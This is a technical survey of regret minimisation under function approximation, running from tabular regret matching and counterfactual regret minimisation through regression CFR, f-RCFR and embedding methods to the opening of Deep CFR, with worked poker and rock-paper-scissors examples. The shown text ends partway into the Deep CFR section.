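# Regret guarantees with neural networks: from lookup tables to deep reinforcement learning

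## Regret and what a lookup table guarantees

Regret minimisation is a branch of learning theory about agents that learn while repeatedly making the same kind of decision. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned with the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is "no-regret" if this shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Computer scientists use regret in two ways. They compute equilibria of games with hidden information, especially poker, by having two copies of a no-regret learner play each other. They also use regret to measure how well an agent explores in reinforcement learning, where it starts without knowing its environment and loses reward through its mistakes as it learns.

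In both areas most of the proofs concern tabular algorithms, which store a separate number for every situation and every action. Interesting problems have too many situations for that. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* puts two-player limit Texas hold'em, one of the smaller forms of poker, at about 3.19 × 10^14 distinct decision points. The usual solution is function approximation, which replaces the table with a parameterised function, these days mostly a neural network, that generalises from situations it has encountered to new ones. How much of a proof still holds after this change depends on which properties of the table the proof used, and identifying those properties requires going through the tabular theory.

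### One learner, any opponent

Take a learner with a finite set $A$ of actions. In round $t$ it commits to a mixture $x_t$, a probability for each action. Then it sees the payoff $g_t(a)$ that each action would have brought, and it earns the average of those payoffs under its mixture, written $\langle g_t, x_t\rangle$. Its external regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=\max_{a\in A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(a)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g_t,x_t\rangle .$$

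The benchmark is one fixed action played for the whole sequence against the same opponent moves. The definition does not depend on where the payoffs come from, so the opponent may be random, stupid or malicious, and may know $x_t$ before choosing.

Always playing the action that has done best so far can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. Farina (2024), in *Learning in games*, gives an example with two actions whose payoffs are (0, ½) in the first round and then alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). A learner that starts with action one and follows this strategy earns nothing, because it always picks the action that had the higher payoff in the previous round. Either fixed action would have earned a point every second round.

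Regret matching softens the rule. The learner keeps one running total per action, the accumulated regret

$$R_t(a)=\sum_{\tau\le t}\bigl(g_\tau(a)-\langle g_\tau,x_\tau\rangle\bigr),$$

and plays each action in proportion to the positive part of its total:

$$x_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_t(a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R_t(b),0)} .$$

If no total is positive, any mixture will do, and the uniform one is customary. The name comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Their main theorem concerns a more elaborate procedure, which keeps a separate regret for every pair of actions, one played and one that could have been played instead. The simple version above appears in their discussion section, with a theorem that its average regret tends to zero whatever the other players do. They trace that property back to Hannan's 1957 work.

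Rock-paper-scissors shows the arithmetic. A win pays 1, a loss −1, a draw 0. The learner starts uniform and meets paper, then rock.

| Round | Mixture (rock, paper, scissors) | Opponent plays | Payoff of each action | Learner earns | Accumulated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | paper | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | rock | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | (0, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2/3, 1/3) | | | | |

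After round one only scissors has positive regret, so the learner plays scissors with certainty and walks into rock. That costs it a point. Compared with what it earned, rock would have been better by 1 and paper by 2, which brings the totals to (0, 2, 1), and so the learner next plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. The totals agree with the definition: always playing paper would have earned 0 + 1 = 1, the learner has −1, and the regret is 2. (The tutorial by Neller and Lanctot (2013), *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, works a similar example but measures regret against the action the learner happened to draw, so its numbers come out differently.)

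The proof is short, and it matters later because it shows exactly where a table helps. The regrets of a single round average to zero under the learner's own mixture, which is proportional to the positive accumulated regrets, so each round's regret vector is perpendicular to the vector of positive totals. In round two above, the step (1, 2, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 0, 1). By Pythagoras, adding a perpendicular step increases the squared length of the total by the step's own squared length, and setting negative entries to zero cannot lengthen the result. After $T$ rounds the squared length is at most $T$ times a constant, so for payoffs between −1 and 1 the length, and with it the largest regret, is at most of order $\sqrt{|A|\,T}$. Dividing by $T$ gives an average regret that falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$.

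Hedge, also known as exponential weights or multiplicative weights, replaces the positive part by a softmax:

$$x_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\exp(\eta R_t(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\eta R_t(b))},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=1$ the payoffs of the two rounds above lead to about 9% rock, 67% paper and 24% scissors. Hedge never drops an action entirely, which regret matching does all the time. Adding the same number to every entry leaves a softmax unchanged, so Hedge can work from accumulated payoffs and ignore its own earnings. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, analysed an equivalent rule that multiplies an action's weight by a fixed fraction raised to the power of its loss. With $\eta$ set to about $\sqrt{\log|A|/T}$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log|A|}$, a much gentler dependence on the number of actions than regret matching has. In practice, Farina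 notes, regret matching and its variants tend to win anyway, and they have no step size to tune. One popular variant, regret matching plus, resets negative totals to zero after every round, so that an action with a bad past can come back quickly.

### Two learners against each other

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a regret guarantee limits how far a learner's average payoff can fall below the value of the game, the amount that perfect play secures. The shortfall is at most the average regret. Freund and Schapire used this bound to give a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem.

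Self-play gets more out of it. Let $u(x,y)$ be the payoff to player one, and let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages of all the mixtures the two players have used. Suppose both have average regret at most $\varepsilon$. For player one and player two respectively,

$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \frac1T\sum_t u(x_t,y_t)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le\varepsilon .$$

Add the two inequalities and the actual earnings cancel:

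$$\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)\le 2\varepsilon .$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating alone from the pair $(\bar x,\bar y)$. When $\varepsilon=0$, the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum, and in other games low regret leads only to weaker kinds of equilibrium.

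The left-hand side of that last inequality is also the usual measure in experiments, where it is called exploitability. It is how much a perfect opponent can win against a strategy, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Definitions differ by a factor of two between papers, so comparing exploitability figures requires checking which definition each paper uses. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games*, add up the winnings of two perfect opponents, one against each player. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, use this sum for matrix games and half of it for game trees.

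The theorem covers only the average strategy. The last iterate, the mixture a learner holds at the end, can cycle forever while the averages converge. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one player leans towards paper, the other learns scissors, the first learns rock, and so on. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard algorithm for poker, diverges in this sense even on that game, so an implementation has to keep a second table for the average. In 2026, Li and Huang's *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* proved that the last iterate of one modified form of regret matching reaches a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Near a unique equilibrium, its distance from that equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round if the step size meets a certain condition. Their follow-up, *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call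 Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, obtained linear rates with one payoff evaluation per round instead of two. Both results are for matrix games, not game trees.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Poker is a tree of successive decisions, and a strategy must specify what to do in every situation that might come up. One could list every complete strategy as a row of a matrix and run regret matching on it, but the number of rows grows exponentially with the size of the tree. A hundred binary decisions give up to $2^{100}$ rows.

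Zinkevich and colleagues found a way to work on the tree directly. The unit of their method is the information set: all game positions that a player cannot tell apart, given what that player has seen. In poker, positions that differ only in the opponent's hidden cards belong to the same information set, and the player must act the same way in all of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) runs a small regret minimiser, normally regret matching, at every information set. What each one needs is a local payoff to learn from. For player $i$ and information set $I$ this is the counterfactual value

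$$v_i(\sigma,I)=\sum_{z\in Z_I}\pi^{\sigma}_{-i}(z[I])\;\pi^{\sigma}(z[I],z)\;u_i(z).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the current pair of strategies, $Z_I$ is the set of game endings that pass through $I$, and $z[I]$ is the position in $I$ that the ending $z$ passes through. The first factor is the probability that chance and the opponent would bring the game to that position if player $i$ were trying to get there. The second is the probability of reaching $z$ from there, and $u_i(z)$ is player $i$'s payoff. A player facing a bet thus weighs each hand the opponent might hold by how likely the opponent was to bet with it.

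The first factor leaves out player $i$'s own probability of reaching $I$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this keeps the updates from vanishing at information sets the player currently avoids. Otherwise, a player who had stopped entering a line of play could never learn that it had become good.

The regret for action $a$ at $I$ is the counterfactual value of always choosing $a$ there, minus the value of the current mixture, summed over iterations. Write it $R_T(I,a)$. The central result is that the regret of the whole strategy is no larger than the sum of the local ones:

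$$R_T\;\le\;\sum_{I\in\mathcal I_i}\max_a\,\max(R_T(I,a),0).$$

To see why, turn the current strategy into some fixed rival strategy one information set at a time. The total gain splits into one term per information set, and each term is a local counterfactual regret multiplied by the rival's probability of going there, which is at most one. Regret matching keeps each local regret of order $\sqrt T$, and the bound follows:

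$$R_T\;\le\;\Delta\,|\mathcal I_i|\,\sqrt{|A|\,T},$$

with $\Delta$ the gap between the best and the worst payoff, $|\mathcal I_i|$ the number of player $i$'s information sets and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Divide by $T$, apply the self-play theorem, and the average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

The average strategy at $I$ must weight each iteration's mixture by the player's own probability of reaching $I$ in that iteration. Suppose a player reaches $I$ with probability 0.9 in one iteration and always bets there, and in another reaches it with probability 0.1 and never bets. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between the two complete strategies would bet 90% of the time on reaching $I$, but a plain average of the mixtures would wrongly give 50%.

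A table for the full game of hold'em was too large for Zinkevich and colleagues, so they sorted the possible cards into ten groups per betting round by a measure of hand strength. This cut the game from about 9 × 10^17 states to 1.65 × 10^12 and left 5.73 × 10^7 information sets. The method, called abstraction, is inexact because the strategy must play all hands in a group the same way. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, a perfect opponent confined to the same simplified game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the strategy. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The 2.2 figure is not a guarantee against opponents from outside the abstraction, though the ten-group strategy did beat a five-group one by 20 thousandths of a small bet per hand in matches of the full game.

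With $5.73\times10^7$ information sets and $2\times10^9$ iterations, the general bound allows an average regret of more than a thousand times the payoff range, so it rules nothing out. The algorithm did far better in practice. It also scaled better, since the number of iterations needed grew linearly with the number of information sets in the experiments, while under the bound it grows with the square. Zinkevich and colleagues also give a tighter bound specific to poker, and Lanctot and colleagues later replaced the count of information sets with a quantity that lies between that count and its square root, depending on the game. Even so, proofs about CFR mostly show that the method converges, and they predict poorly how many iterations it needs.

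### Sampling the tree

Plain CFR traverses the whole game tree in every iteration. Lanctot and colleagues showed that sampling part of the tree is enough, provided the sampled values are right on average. They ensure this with importance sampling, which divides the contribution of each sampled ending $z$ by the probability $q(z)$ of sampling it. An ending sampled one time in fifty then counts fifty times as much when it is sampled, so the expected update equals the exact one.

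They proposed two schemes. External sampling draws one action at random wherever chance or the opponent moves, but tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating. The probability of sampling an ending then equals the opponent-and-chance factor in the counterfactual value, so the two cancel and leave no large weights. With high probability, external sampling needs only a constant factor more iterations than full CFR, while in a balanced game the work per iteration drops to roughly the square root of the tree's size. Outcome sampling plays out a single game and updates only the information sets along the way. It needs only samples of the opponent's play, not the opponent's strategy. Its regret bound has an additional factor of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability with which the scheme samples any ending that matters.

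In the card game Goofspiel, one iteration of full CFR took 110 seconds, compared with 150 milliseconds for external sampling and 150 microseconds for outcome sampling. To bring exploitability under 0.5, full CFR had to visit 2.5 billion positions and the sampled versions a few million. However, outcome sampling did worse than full CFR in a variant of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. Sampling still made the largest games tractable. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, sampled variants of CFR computed the offline strategies of Libratus and Pluribus, the poker programs that beat professional players.

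This noise is easy to handle with a table. Each sampled regret goes into a running sum, where positive and negative errors cancel, and nobody has to decide how much to trust any single sample. The variance of the importance weights matters much more once a network has to fit the samples.

### Regret in exploration

The second use of regret has a single agent and no opponent. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and random transitions. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Write $V^{*}(s_1)$ for the expected total reward of the optimal policy from the starting state and $V^{\pi_k}(s_1)$ for that of the policy the agent follows in episode $k$. Regret over $K$ episodes is the total shortfall:

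$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(V^{*}(s_1)-V^{\pi_k}(s_1)\bigr).$$

An MDP is easier than a game in that the environment does not adapt to the agent, but the feedback is much poorer. A learner in a matrix game sees the reward every action would have given, whereas an agent in an MDP sees only the consequences of the actions it took. It cannot observe a reward at the far end of a corridor until it has walked there. If the corridor has 30 steps and a wrong turn at any of them sends the agent back to the start, an agent that chooses randomly between two directions will reach the reward about once in a billion episodes.

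The standard remedy is optimism, which means acting as if uncertain actions were as good as the data still allow. In the tabular version the agent counts how often it has tried action $a$ in state $s$. Call the count $N(s,a)$. From its records it estimates the mean reward $\hat r$ and the transition probabilities $\hat P$. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step and computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')+c\,H\sqrt{\frac{\log(\cdot)}{N(s,a)}},$$

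where $\hat V_{h+1}(s')$ is the largest $\hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$ over actions, the constant $c$ does not depend on the problem, and the logarithm contains the sizes of the problem and the permitted probability of failure. The agent then takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$. The last term is the bonus. It shrinks as the count grows, and for an action the agent has never tried, the estimate simply takes the highest value possible.

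With high probability the bonuses outweigh the estimation errors everywhere, so $\hat V$ is never below the true optimum. In any episode, then, the agent falls short of optimal by at most the amount it overestimated its own policy, and that amount is roughly the sum of the bonuses it met along the way. Either the optimistic guess was correct and the agent does well, or it was wrong and the agent has just visited the place where it was wrong, which raises the count there. The rest is adding up. For one state-action pair visited $n$ times, the sum $1+1/\sqrt2+\dots+1/\sqrt n$ is at most $2\sqrt n$. Spread the $KH$ steps over $S$ states and $A$ actions in the worst way, and the total comes to order $\sqrt{SAKH}$. The factor $H$ in the bonus makes the regret of order

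$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK},$$

up to logarithms and a term that hardly grows with $K$. A more careful bonus, which takes the variance of the next state's value into account, improves this to $H\sqrt{SAK}$. When the transition rules are the same at every step and $K$ is large, no algorithm can beat that by more than logarithmic factors.

For 1,000 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, and ignoring constants, that better rate reduces the average shortfall to one point out of a possible twenty after about four million episodes. If the states are the screens of a video game, however, $S$ is enormous and the agent almost never sees the same state twice. Nearly every count then stays at zero or one, and the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

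### What goes missing without the table

A table returns exactly the values the algorithm stored in it. The proof for regret matching relies on this, since each round's regrets are at a right angle to the accumulated regrets only if the learner plays in exact proportion to the true totals. A network returns only approximate totals, and the approximation error changes the angle slightly in every round. Unless the errors shrink, they can add a term to the regret that grows in proportion to $T$. CFR sums these errors over information sets. The values a network learns from are also mostly samples, and under outcome sampling a few of them are huge. A table can simply add noisy samples to a running sum, whereas a network has to fit them by regression with limited data and training time.

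Changing one entry of a table leaves all the others alone, and CFR depends on this when it treats every information set as a separate learning problem. In a network, all situations share the same weights, so a training step that corrects one output also shifts others (interference), sometimes at information sets where the old output was fine. Sharing weights is also the reason to use a network, because it lets the network learn about hold'em positions that never come up in training. But it only helps where the training data resemble the situations that matter. Full CFR visits every information set in every iteration, whereas self-play data cover only the situations that the current players reach. Poor coverage leaves the network's outputs elsewhere unconstrained, including on lines of play that a clever opponent would steer towards.

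With a table, tracking the average strategy takes a second table and one addition per entry. Averaging the weights of two networks, however, does not average their strategies, so a neural network method has to store old copies of the network, train another network to imitate the whole history of play, or find an algorithm whose last iterate is good enough to use.

Replacing the table with a network hurts exploration mainly because it removes the visit count $N(s,a)$. A count of zero clearly shows that the agent has never tried action $a$ in state $s$, and the optimism proof relies on this information. A network extrapolates when given a state unlike anything in its training data, and its output doesn't show whether the estimate is well-founded. Any optimistic method without a table therefore needs another measure of uncertainty that is large where the network is guessing. There is a clean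 one when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but finding one for neural networks in general is much harder.

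## Regression CFR: estimating regrets instead of storing them

Waugh, Morrill and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation*, replaced CFR's table of regrets with a learned function and analyzed how this affects the regret guarantee. Their algorithm, regression CFR, still walks the whole game tree in every iteration, computes exact counterfactual regrets and plays by regret matching. But a single regressor, a function fitted to data and shared by all information sets, now estimates the accumulated regrets that regret matching uses.

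The regressor takes as input a list of features $\varphi(I,a)$ for each pair of information set $I$ and action $a$. In poker these might be the chance that the hand wins, the size of the pot and whether the action is a fold. After every iteration the algorithm adds the newly computed regrets to a training set and refits the regressor to minimise squared error. The mean of a set of values is the single number that minimises squared error, so the output $f(\varphi(I,a))$ approximates the average regret so far. Multiplying it by the number of iterations $t$ gives an estimate of the accumulated regret, which regret matching uses in place of the true total. Two hands with similar features get similar estimates, so regrets computed for one also inform the estimate for the other.

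### The theorem and its error term

Take a single decision first. Let $R_t$ be the vector of true accumulated regrets, $\tilde R_t$ the estimates, and $G$ the largest possible squared length of a payoff vector. If the distance $\lVert R_t-\tilde R_t\rVert_2$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in every round, Waugh and colleagues' theorem bounds the regret by

$$\sqrt{T\,G+2T\sqrt{G}\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, this is the ordinary guarantee for regret matching. The $\varepsilon$ is outside the inner root, as in the derivation in the paper's appendix, though the formula is easy to misread. Doubling all payoffs doubles the regrets and their errors and quadruples $G$, so both terms under the outer root must quadruple, which happens only if $\varepsilon$ is outside the inner root. For a whole game, the bound is this expression times the player's number of information sets, as in CFR.

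The proof starts from the right angle in the tabular argument. Write $R^+$ for the accumulated regrets with negative entries set to zero, and $r$ for the regrets of the next round. Exact regret matching makes $\langle R^+,r\rangle$ zero whatever the opponent does, which is a case of a condition named after the statistician David Blackwell. A learner that plays from estimates satisfies only an approximate Blackwell condition,

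$$\langle R^+,r\rangle\le\varepsilon_t \quad\text{for every possible payoff vector.}$$

Each round then increases the squared length of $R^+$ by at most the squared length of $r$ plus $2\varepsilon_t$. Summing over rounds and taking the square root gives a regret bound with the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$ under the square root.

The remaining step is to bound $\varepsilon_t$ by the regressor's error, and the original proof of this step contains a mistake. It rescales the estimates so that their positive parts have the same sum as the true ones, and assumes that this cannot move them further from the true values. Morrill, who co-wrote the original paper, gave a counterexample in *Using Regret Estimation to Solve Games Compactly* (2016). If the true totals are (1, 0) and the estimates are (0, ½), the distance between them is about 1.12. Rescaling the estimates to (0, 1) increases it to 1.41.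 Morrill repaired the proof with a larger constant, and the convergence result still holds.

D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2020), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, later found a tighter constant. For regret matching, their argument comes down to one line. The learner plays in proportion to its estimates, so $r$ is at a right angle to the estimated totals $\tilde R^+$, and only the errors are left:

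$$\langle R^+,r\rangle=\sum_a\bigl(R^+(a)-\tilde R^+(a)\bigr)\,r(a)\;\le\;2U\,\lVert R^+-\tilde R^+\rVert_1 .$$

Here $U$ is the largest absolute payoff, so no single-round regret exceeds $2U$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute errors over actions.

The rock-paper-scissors learner from the previous section had accumulated regrets (0, 2, 1) after two rounds. Suppose the regressor's estimates are (0.5, 2, 1). The learner then plays (1/7, 4/7, 2/7) instead of the (0, 2/3, 1/3) it would play with the true regrets. In the worst case, the opponent plays paper. The learner earns 1/7 on average and rock would have lost 1, so rock's regret for the round is −8/7. Multiplying this by the error in rock's estimate, −0.5 (true minus estimated), gives a violation of 4/7. The general bound is $2\times1\times0.5=1$, less than twice the actual violation.

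### How fast the error has to shrink

For the full $\sqrt T$ regret rate, the theorem requires the error in the accumulated regret to be at most a constant $\varepsilon$. The regressor predicts the average regret, which the algorithm multiplies by $t$, so the error in the average must be at most $\varepsilon/t$. After 100,000 iterations, keeping the accumulated error below 1 means predicting the average regret to within 0.00001.

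Convergence alone needs less. With D'Orazio and colleagues' constant, the average regret at one information set is at most

$$\frac1T\sqrt{4U^2(|A|-1)\,T+4U\sum_{t}\lVert R_t^+-\tilde R_t^+\rVert_1}\,,$$

which tends to zero as long as the summed errors grow more slowly than $T^2$. If the average error falls like $1/\sqrt t$, for instance, the accumulated error grows like $\sqrt t$, and the average regret still shrinks, at the slow rate of $T^{-1/4}$.

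If a constant bias puts the predicted averages off by a total of $\delta$ in every round, the accumulated error in round $t$ is $t\delta$. These errors add up to about $\delta T^2/2$, so the bound levels off at $\sqrt{2U\delta}$ however long the algorithm runs. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and $\delta=0.01$, this limit is 0.14, and reducing $\delta$ to a quarter of its value only halves the limit. In a game the limits add up over information sets, so with a hundred information sets the bound would allow an average regret of 14, even though no payoff exceeds 1. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm converges with accurate enough regressors, but it cannot be used to certify a particular strategy computed with a particular regressor.

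The training loss does not measure the relevant error. The regressor fits the regrets of individual iterations, which fluctuate, so its squared error stays above zero even when it predicts every average perfectly. Waugh and colleagues point out that giving every action its own indicator feature, with suitable regularisation, is a sure way to remove the bias in the long run, because the regressor can move from shared estimates towards exact ones as data accumulate. In a game, this requires a feature for every information set and action, which makes the regressor at least as large as the table it was meant to replace.

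### Abstraction as a regressor

The older way of shrinking a game, which sorts similar hands into groups that must be played the same way, is a special case of regression CFR. CFR on the grouped game keeps one set of totals per group and adds every member's regrets to it. Regret matching depends only on the proportions between the totals, so dividing them by the size of the group doesn't change the strategy. A table of groups is therefore a regressor that predicts the group's average regrets for every member.

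Grouping hands together introduces bias. Suppose one hand has accumulated regrets of 4 for betting and −2 for checking, and another has −2 and 4. With separate entries, the first hand always bets and the second always checks. If the hands share entries, their regrets add up to 2 for each action, and both hands bet half the time. More iterations do not help, because the shared entries cannot represent the difference between the hands. The permanent floor in the regret bound corresponds to this loss from abstraction.

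A linear model or a tree is a softer kind of grouping, in which hands influence one another's estimates without becoming identical. This grouping also changes during the computation, whereas a designer who groups hands in advance has to guess which distinctions will matter. That guess is risky in games with hidden information. Players avoid some lines of play only because the opponent could punish them there, so a grouping fitted closely to equilibrium play can blur the situations that deter players from deviating. Finer groupings sometimes even produce strategies that are easier to exploit. Regression CFR refits its model to the regrets of the current strategies, including regrets on lines that a good player will eventually abandon.

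### Leduc hold'em

Waugh and colleagues tested the idea on Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. The deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, one public card is turned up and the players bet again. Bets and raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most one bet and one raise per round. A player whose card matches the public card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. After merging situations that differ only in suits, the game has 672 combinations of information set and action.

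The regressor was a regression tree, which sorts the training data by a series of yes-or-no tests on the features and predicts the average value of the examples with the same results. Waugh and colleagues used eight features and an error threshold that controlled the tree's size. They compared trees with manually designed groupings of similar size. A dot in a grouping's name separates ranks that the player can tell apart, so J.QK distinguishes a jack from the rest but not a queen from a king. After the public card appears, the groupings record only whether it makes a pair. All strategies were computed with 100,000 iterations, and each match ran for 30 million hands.

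| Tree size, share of full game | Grouping of similar size | Tree's winnings per hand (thousandths of a chip) |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | JQK | 319.5 |
| 47% | J.QK | 140.3 |
| 47% | JQ.K | 14.2 |
| 66% | J.Q.K | 33.7 |

The difference in exploitability was larger. The grouping J.Q.K was sixteen times as exploitable as the slightly smaller 66% tree, and JQ.K was three and a half times as exploitable as the 47% tree. Every tree at first improved as fast as tabular CFR, then its exploitability reached a plateau, which was higher for smaller trees. With the threshold at zero, the tree grew to 96% of the full game and matched tabular CFR throughout. The plateaus are consistent with a constant bias, but they don't show whether the worst-case formula predicts their height correctly.

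These experiments tested how well compressed regrets work, but they did not save much memory because the program kept training data covering the whole game and stored the average strategy exactly in a table. It also did no sampling. Waugh and colleagues expected that sampled regrets would need low-variance schemes to work with a regressor, a problem that arose in Deep CFR, the neural successor.

Morrill's thesis addressed the memory problem with what he calls bootstrapping. The algorithm adds the newest regret to its own previous estimate and trains on the result, so it doesn't have to store regrets. Errors in the estimates can carry over into later targets and compound. The bootstrapped versions were usually a little worse, but still beat many of the groupings.

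He also noticed that regression CFR uses capacity to distinguish bad actions from terrible ones, even though regret matching treats a total of 0 and a total of −100 identically. This happens because squared error heavily penalizes a regressor for confusing the two. His variant, RCFR+, borrows the reset from regret matching plus and trains on totals that never go below zero. It has a similar regret bound, and it was less exploitable than the plain version at every size in Leduc hold'em and in a one-card poker game with free bet sizes and 3,200 combinations.

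In the one-card game, the competing abstractions restricted the bets instead of grouping the cards, and they were harder to beat. One that allowed only folding, checking, calling and betting everything outperformed RCFR+ at the same size, and RCFR+ needed a representation 2% larger to overtake it. A regressor does not easily reproduce this abstraction's advantage of ruling out small bets, which are profitable only if the player also handles the later decisions well.

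### Softmax in place of regret matching

Regret matching sets negative regret totals to zero, which is the same function as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) in many neural networks. Most reinforcement learning uses a softmax instead, which is equivalent to Hedge when the regrets are exact. D'Orazio and colleagues extended the theory to a family of such link functions, which convert regrets into action weights, and named the resulting algorithm f-RCFR. POLITEX and NeuRD, two reinforcement learning algorithms, are closely related to its softmax version.

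For the softmax with temperature $\tau$ (the inverse of Hedge's step size), the average regret at one information set is at most

$$\frac1T\Bigl(\tau\ln|A|+2U\sum_t\lVert x_t-\tilde x_t\rVert_1\Bigr)+\frac{2U^2}{\tau},$$

where $x_t$ is the mixture that the true regrets would produce and $\tilde x_t$ the one the learner plays. The number of actions enters only through a logarithm, as it does for Hedge with a table. The error term has lost its square root, which looks like a disadvantage, because the square root of a large sum is much smaller than the sum. But the two bounds measure different errors. The ReLU bound counts errors in accumulated regret, which can grow without limit, and the softmax bound counts distances between probability distributions, which never exceed 2.

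Whether the ReLU or the softmax policy is better depends on the size of the regrets. In the rock-paper-scissors example, estimating (0, 2, 1) as (0.5, 2, 1) changes the ReLU policy's probabilities by a total of 0.29 and those of a softmax policy with $\tau=1$ by only 0.10. But if two actions have total regrets of 100 and 98 and the regressor swaps them, the ReLU policy's probability of the first action falls only from 50.5% to 49.5%, while the softmax policy's falls from 88% to 12%.

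The experiments used Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets when suits count separately, and two versions of goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards from their hands for point cards without seeing each other's bids. The version the paper calls "goofspiel" has five ranks, point cards in a fixed order and 2,124 information sets. The version it calls "random goofspiel" has four ranks, shuffled point cards and 3,608 information sets.

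To control the approximation error, D'Orazio and colleagues split the information sets at random into ten buckets, repeated this many times, and gave a linear model the bucket memberships as features. Using more of these partitions gave a finer description and smaller errors. Because the model is linear, adding the weights fitted in each iteration gives the same model as fitting the summed regrets, so the program could discard old data. They kept the average strategy in an exact table to isolate the effect of the link function.

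After 100,000 iterations, the softmax had lower exploitability than the ReLU family at moderate error (30 or 40 partitions for Leduc hold'em and 60 or 90 for the larger random goofspiel). With many partitions, and therefore small errors, the ReLU family did better. In plain goofspiel the softmax had no advantage at any setting. D'Orazio and colleagues compare the best of five softmax temperatures with the best of five ReLU exponents (ordinary regret matching is the exponent 1), which could bias the comparison in either direction. In Leduc hold'em at moderate error, though, exploitability levelled off lower with every softmax setting than with any ReLU setting, so choosing the best settings does not explain that result. The games are tiny and the features random, so the crossover point is unlikely to carry over to a neural network playing hold'em.

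D'Orazio's thesis, *Regret Minimization with Function Approximation in Extensive-Form Games*, which extends the joint paper, compared f-RCFR with a version that resets negative regret totals, as RCFR+ does. Here too, resetting gave better results, and it made better use of the model's capacity.

### Pre-trained embeddings

*No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) goes back to compressing the game before solving it, but lets each hand belong partly to several groups. It describes each poker hand by an embedding, a list of weights that add up to one, which a neural network learns in advance by predicting how strong the hand is. Each weight belongs to an "advisor", a stored strategy, and the player acts according to the weighted mixture of the advisors' strategies. Regrets are divided by the same weights, so an advisor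 that contributes 30% to a hand's strategy receives 30% of that hand's regrets. Each advisor then updates by regret matching. If each hand has all its weight on one advisor, the method is ordinary grouping.

Fu and colleagues prove less than their title suggests. They show that an advisor's positive regrets shrink if that advisor acts alone at all information sets in its block. When several advisors act together, each one's updates change what the others learn from, and Fu and colleagues offer only the intuition that regrets should tend to fall. They also acknowledge that embedding loses information and that the quality of the final strategy depends on how well the weights suit the game. Because the weights stay fixed during solving, the method cannot redraw the groups as play develops, which regression CFR can do.

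They tested the method on Numeral211 hold'em, a three-round game with a 40-card deck. The second and third betting rounds have 2,250 and 3,957 classes of strategically distinct hands, and each method was limited to 225 and 396 groups or advisors for those rounds. After 1,024 iterations of about a million sampled hands each, the embedding method was clearly less exploitable than three clustering methods, including the one behind Libratus. The comparison equalises the number of groups and advisors but does not count the memory used by the embedding network.

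## Deep CFR: a neural network trained on sampled regrets

Regression CFR walks the whole game tree in every iteration, which is impossible in the games that most need function approximation. An attempt in 2018 to run it on sampled regrets failed. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) made sampling work by using a neural network and changing the quantity it learns. The resulting algorithm, Deep CFR, was the first version of CFR without a table to succeed in large poker games. The network's input is only the visible cards and the bets so far, with no hand-designed features such as the chance of winning.

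### One iteration, step by step

The two players take turns as the traverser, the player whose regrets the algorithm is updating. In each iteration, Deep CFR runs $K$ traversals of the game with external sampling, which tries every action of the traverser and samples all other moves. Each player's current strategy comes from a value network that outputs one number per action. Regret matching turns the positive numbers into probabilities. If no number is positive, Deep CFR plays the action with the highest one, whereas standard regret matching would choose uniformly at random.

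At each of the traverser's decision points, the traversal returns a sampled payoff for every action. Suppose these are −1 for folding, 2 for calling and 4 for raising, and the current strategy calls half the time and raises half the time. The strategy earns 3 on average, and subtracting this from each payoff gives sampled advantages of −4, −1 and 1. Deep CFR stores them in the traverser's memory with the information set and the iteration number.

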